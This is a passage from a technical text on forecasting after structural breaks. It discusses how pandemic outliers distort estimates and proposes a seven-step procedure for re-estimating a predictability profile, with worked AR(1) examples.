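In simulations with sudden breaks, smooth changes and shifting volatility, the method had lower losses than fixed windows or the full sample. It often, but not always, beat an earlier adaptive method whose threshold was set by a formula. On market data, both adaptive methods responded to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic faster than fixed windows did.

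Li and colleagues allow many loss functions, so a forecaster could in principle use log loss and look for the longest window over which a whole forecast distribution remains adequate. But for a profile, this would shorten the window unnecessarily when only the variance has changed.

### The pandemic: a break or a burst of outliers?

US employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020, although a change of even half a million in a month is normally large. Forecasters had to decide whether the economy's dynamics had changed or a few enormous shocks had hit an economy that otherwise worked as before.

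Methods designed for breaks give more weight to recent data, which helps after a break but makes forecasts worse if the apparent break is really an outlier. Suppose a single observation ten periods ago was 30 standard deviations too high. It would raise a forecast based on the average of 100 observations by 0.3 standard deviations. Averaging forecasts across estimation windows would increase the error to 0.8, and using a rolling window of ten observations would increase it to 3.

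Outliers can also sharply lower an estimate of persistence. In an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.5$ and 120 observations, the squared values sum to about 160. A single value of 30 that disappears by the next month adds 900 to that sum but almost nothing to the sum of products of neighbouring values. The estimate of $\phi$ therefore falls to about 0.08, and estimated one-step predictability falls from 0.14 nats to 0.003. A forecaster could easily mistake this for a break that made the series unpredictable.

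Lenza and Primiceri, in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the model's coefficients constant but let the shocks become much larger in March, April and May 2020, with the extra volatility fading afterwards. The estimation therefore gives little weight to the extreme months. They find that dropping those months can be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but greatly understates the uncertainty of forecasts because it ignores the chance that large shocks will continue.

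In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song left their existing model unchanged and excluded the crisis months when estimating it. The model forecast the second quarter of 2020 badly, but its later forecasts were about as good as those of professional forecasters.

Both approaches assume that the coefficients did not change, which forecasters could not check in 2020. Suppose persistence fell from 0.9 to 0.5 during the crisis, and a forecaster has ten years of monthly pre-crisis data. After two normal years, the old and new estimates would differ by about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to notice. If persistence had fallen only to 0.7, they would differ by 1.3 standard errors, and the change would probably go unnoticed.

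### A procedure for re-estimating a profile

Nearly all the evidence above concerns forecast errors, but the best sample for forecasting can be a poor one for estimating a profile. Averaging over windows can likewise produce good forecasts but a poor profile estimate. Suppose persistence fell from 0.9 to 0.5, with 120 old observations and 30 new ones. Fitting an AR(1) to every window from 10 to 150 observations gives an average persistence of about 0.78, ignoring sampling error. The resulting one-step forecasts have an MSFE only 11% above the minimum. But averaging the windows' profiles gives an F(1) of about 0.54 nats, almost four times its true value of 0.14.

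The following procedure takes this into account. It combines steps that researchers have tested with others that extend forecasting results to profiles.

1. Look for outliers before looking for breaks. If a few extreme observations have an obvious cause, leave out every pair that contains one. Schorfheide and Song's results support this for forecasting, but applying it to a profile is an extrapolation. It matters most with the Gaussian formula. The nearest-neighbour method is much less sensitive, because an extreme value affects only a couple of pairs at each horizon and those pairs add almost nothing to the estimate.

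2. Find out what changed. Test the mean and persistence together, and the variance of the shocks separately. Researchers have tested these methods extensively in simulations, although the power is low for recent breaks. A rejection in the test for forecast relevance is useful, but a failure to reject does not show that the profile is still valid.

3. If only the mean or the variance changed, keep the old data. Subtract each regime's own mean, divide by its own standard deviation, and estimate the profile from the whole sample, leaving out pairs that straddle the break. Theory supports this, because neither kind of break alters the long-run profile, and Casini and colleagues' results support using local means. The full procedure with an estimated date is untested, but it seems fairly tolerant of errors. In the shifted white noise from earlier, a date that is wrong by ten observations leaves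 about 0.01 nats of false predictability at one step, compared with 0.14 if the forecaster ignores the shift.

4. If persistence fell, start the new sample somewhat after the estimated break date. Adding just ten old observations to 30 new ones raises estimated persistence from 0.5 to about 0.73. Dropping 13 observations from a new sample of 43 only raises the standard error from 0.13 to 0.16. After a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, ten old observations lower the estimate only to about 0.87, so there is less reason to trim. This rule is an extrapolation from the pooling formula, and nobody seems to have tested it on profiles.

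5. Estimate persistence from the new sample, correct it for small-sample bias, and compute the profile from the result. The bias correction is well established. A forecaster with few new observations could also give the old estimate some weight, by analogy with the optimal weights. If persistence changed by $\Delta$ and the new estimate has a standard error of s, the best weight on a precise old estimate is $s^2/(s^2+\Delta^2)$. With 30 new observations and a true value of 0.5, this is 14% for a change of 0.4 and lowers the typical error by only 7%. For a change of 0.1, the weight is 71% and the error falls by almost half. This is an extrapolation, and it depends on $\Delta$, which the forecaster knows only roughly.

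6. Report a range of usable horizons. Repeat the calculation for several plausible break dates and for both ends of the confidence interval for persistence. If a horizon is usable in some of these cases but not in others, the data do not yet settle whether it is worth forecasting. The intervals for persistence are standard, but their accuracy after a search for the break date is untested here.

7. Check the profile against new forecasts. At each horizon, compare the model's log loss with that of a forecast that uses only the new regime's mean and variance. If that baseline is accurate, the average gain cannot exceed the true predictability, except by chance. This follows from DelSole's identity, though its use after a break is again an extrapolation. With $\phi = 0.5$, the one-step gain averages 0.14 nats and varies with a standard deviation of about 0.5 from one forecast to the next, so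 it takes roughly 50 forecasts for the average to stand two standard errors above zero.
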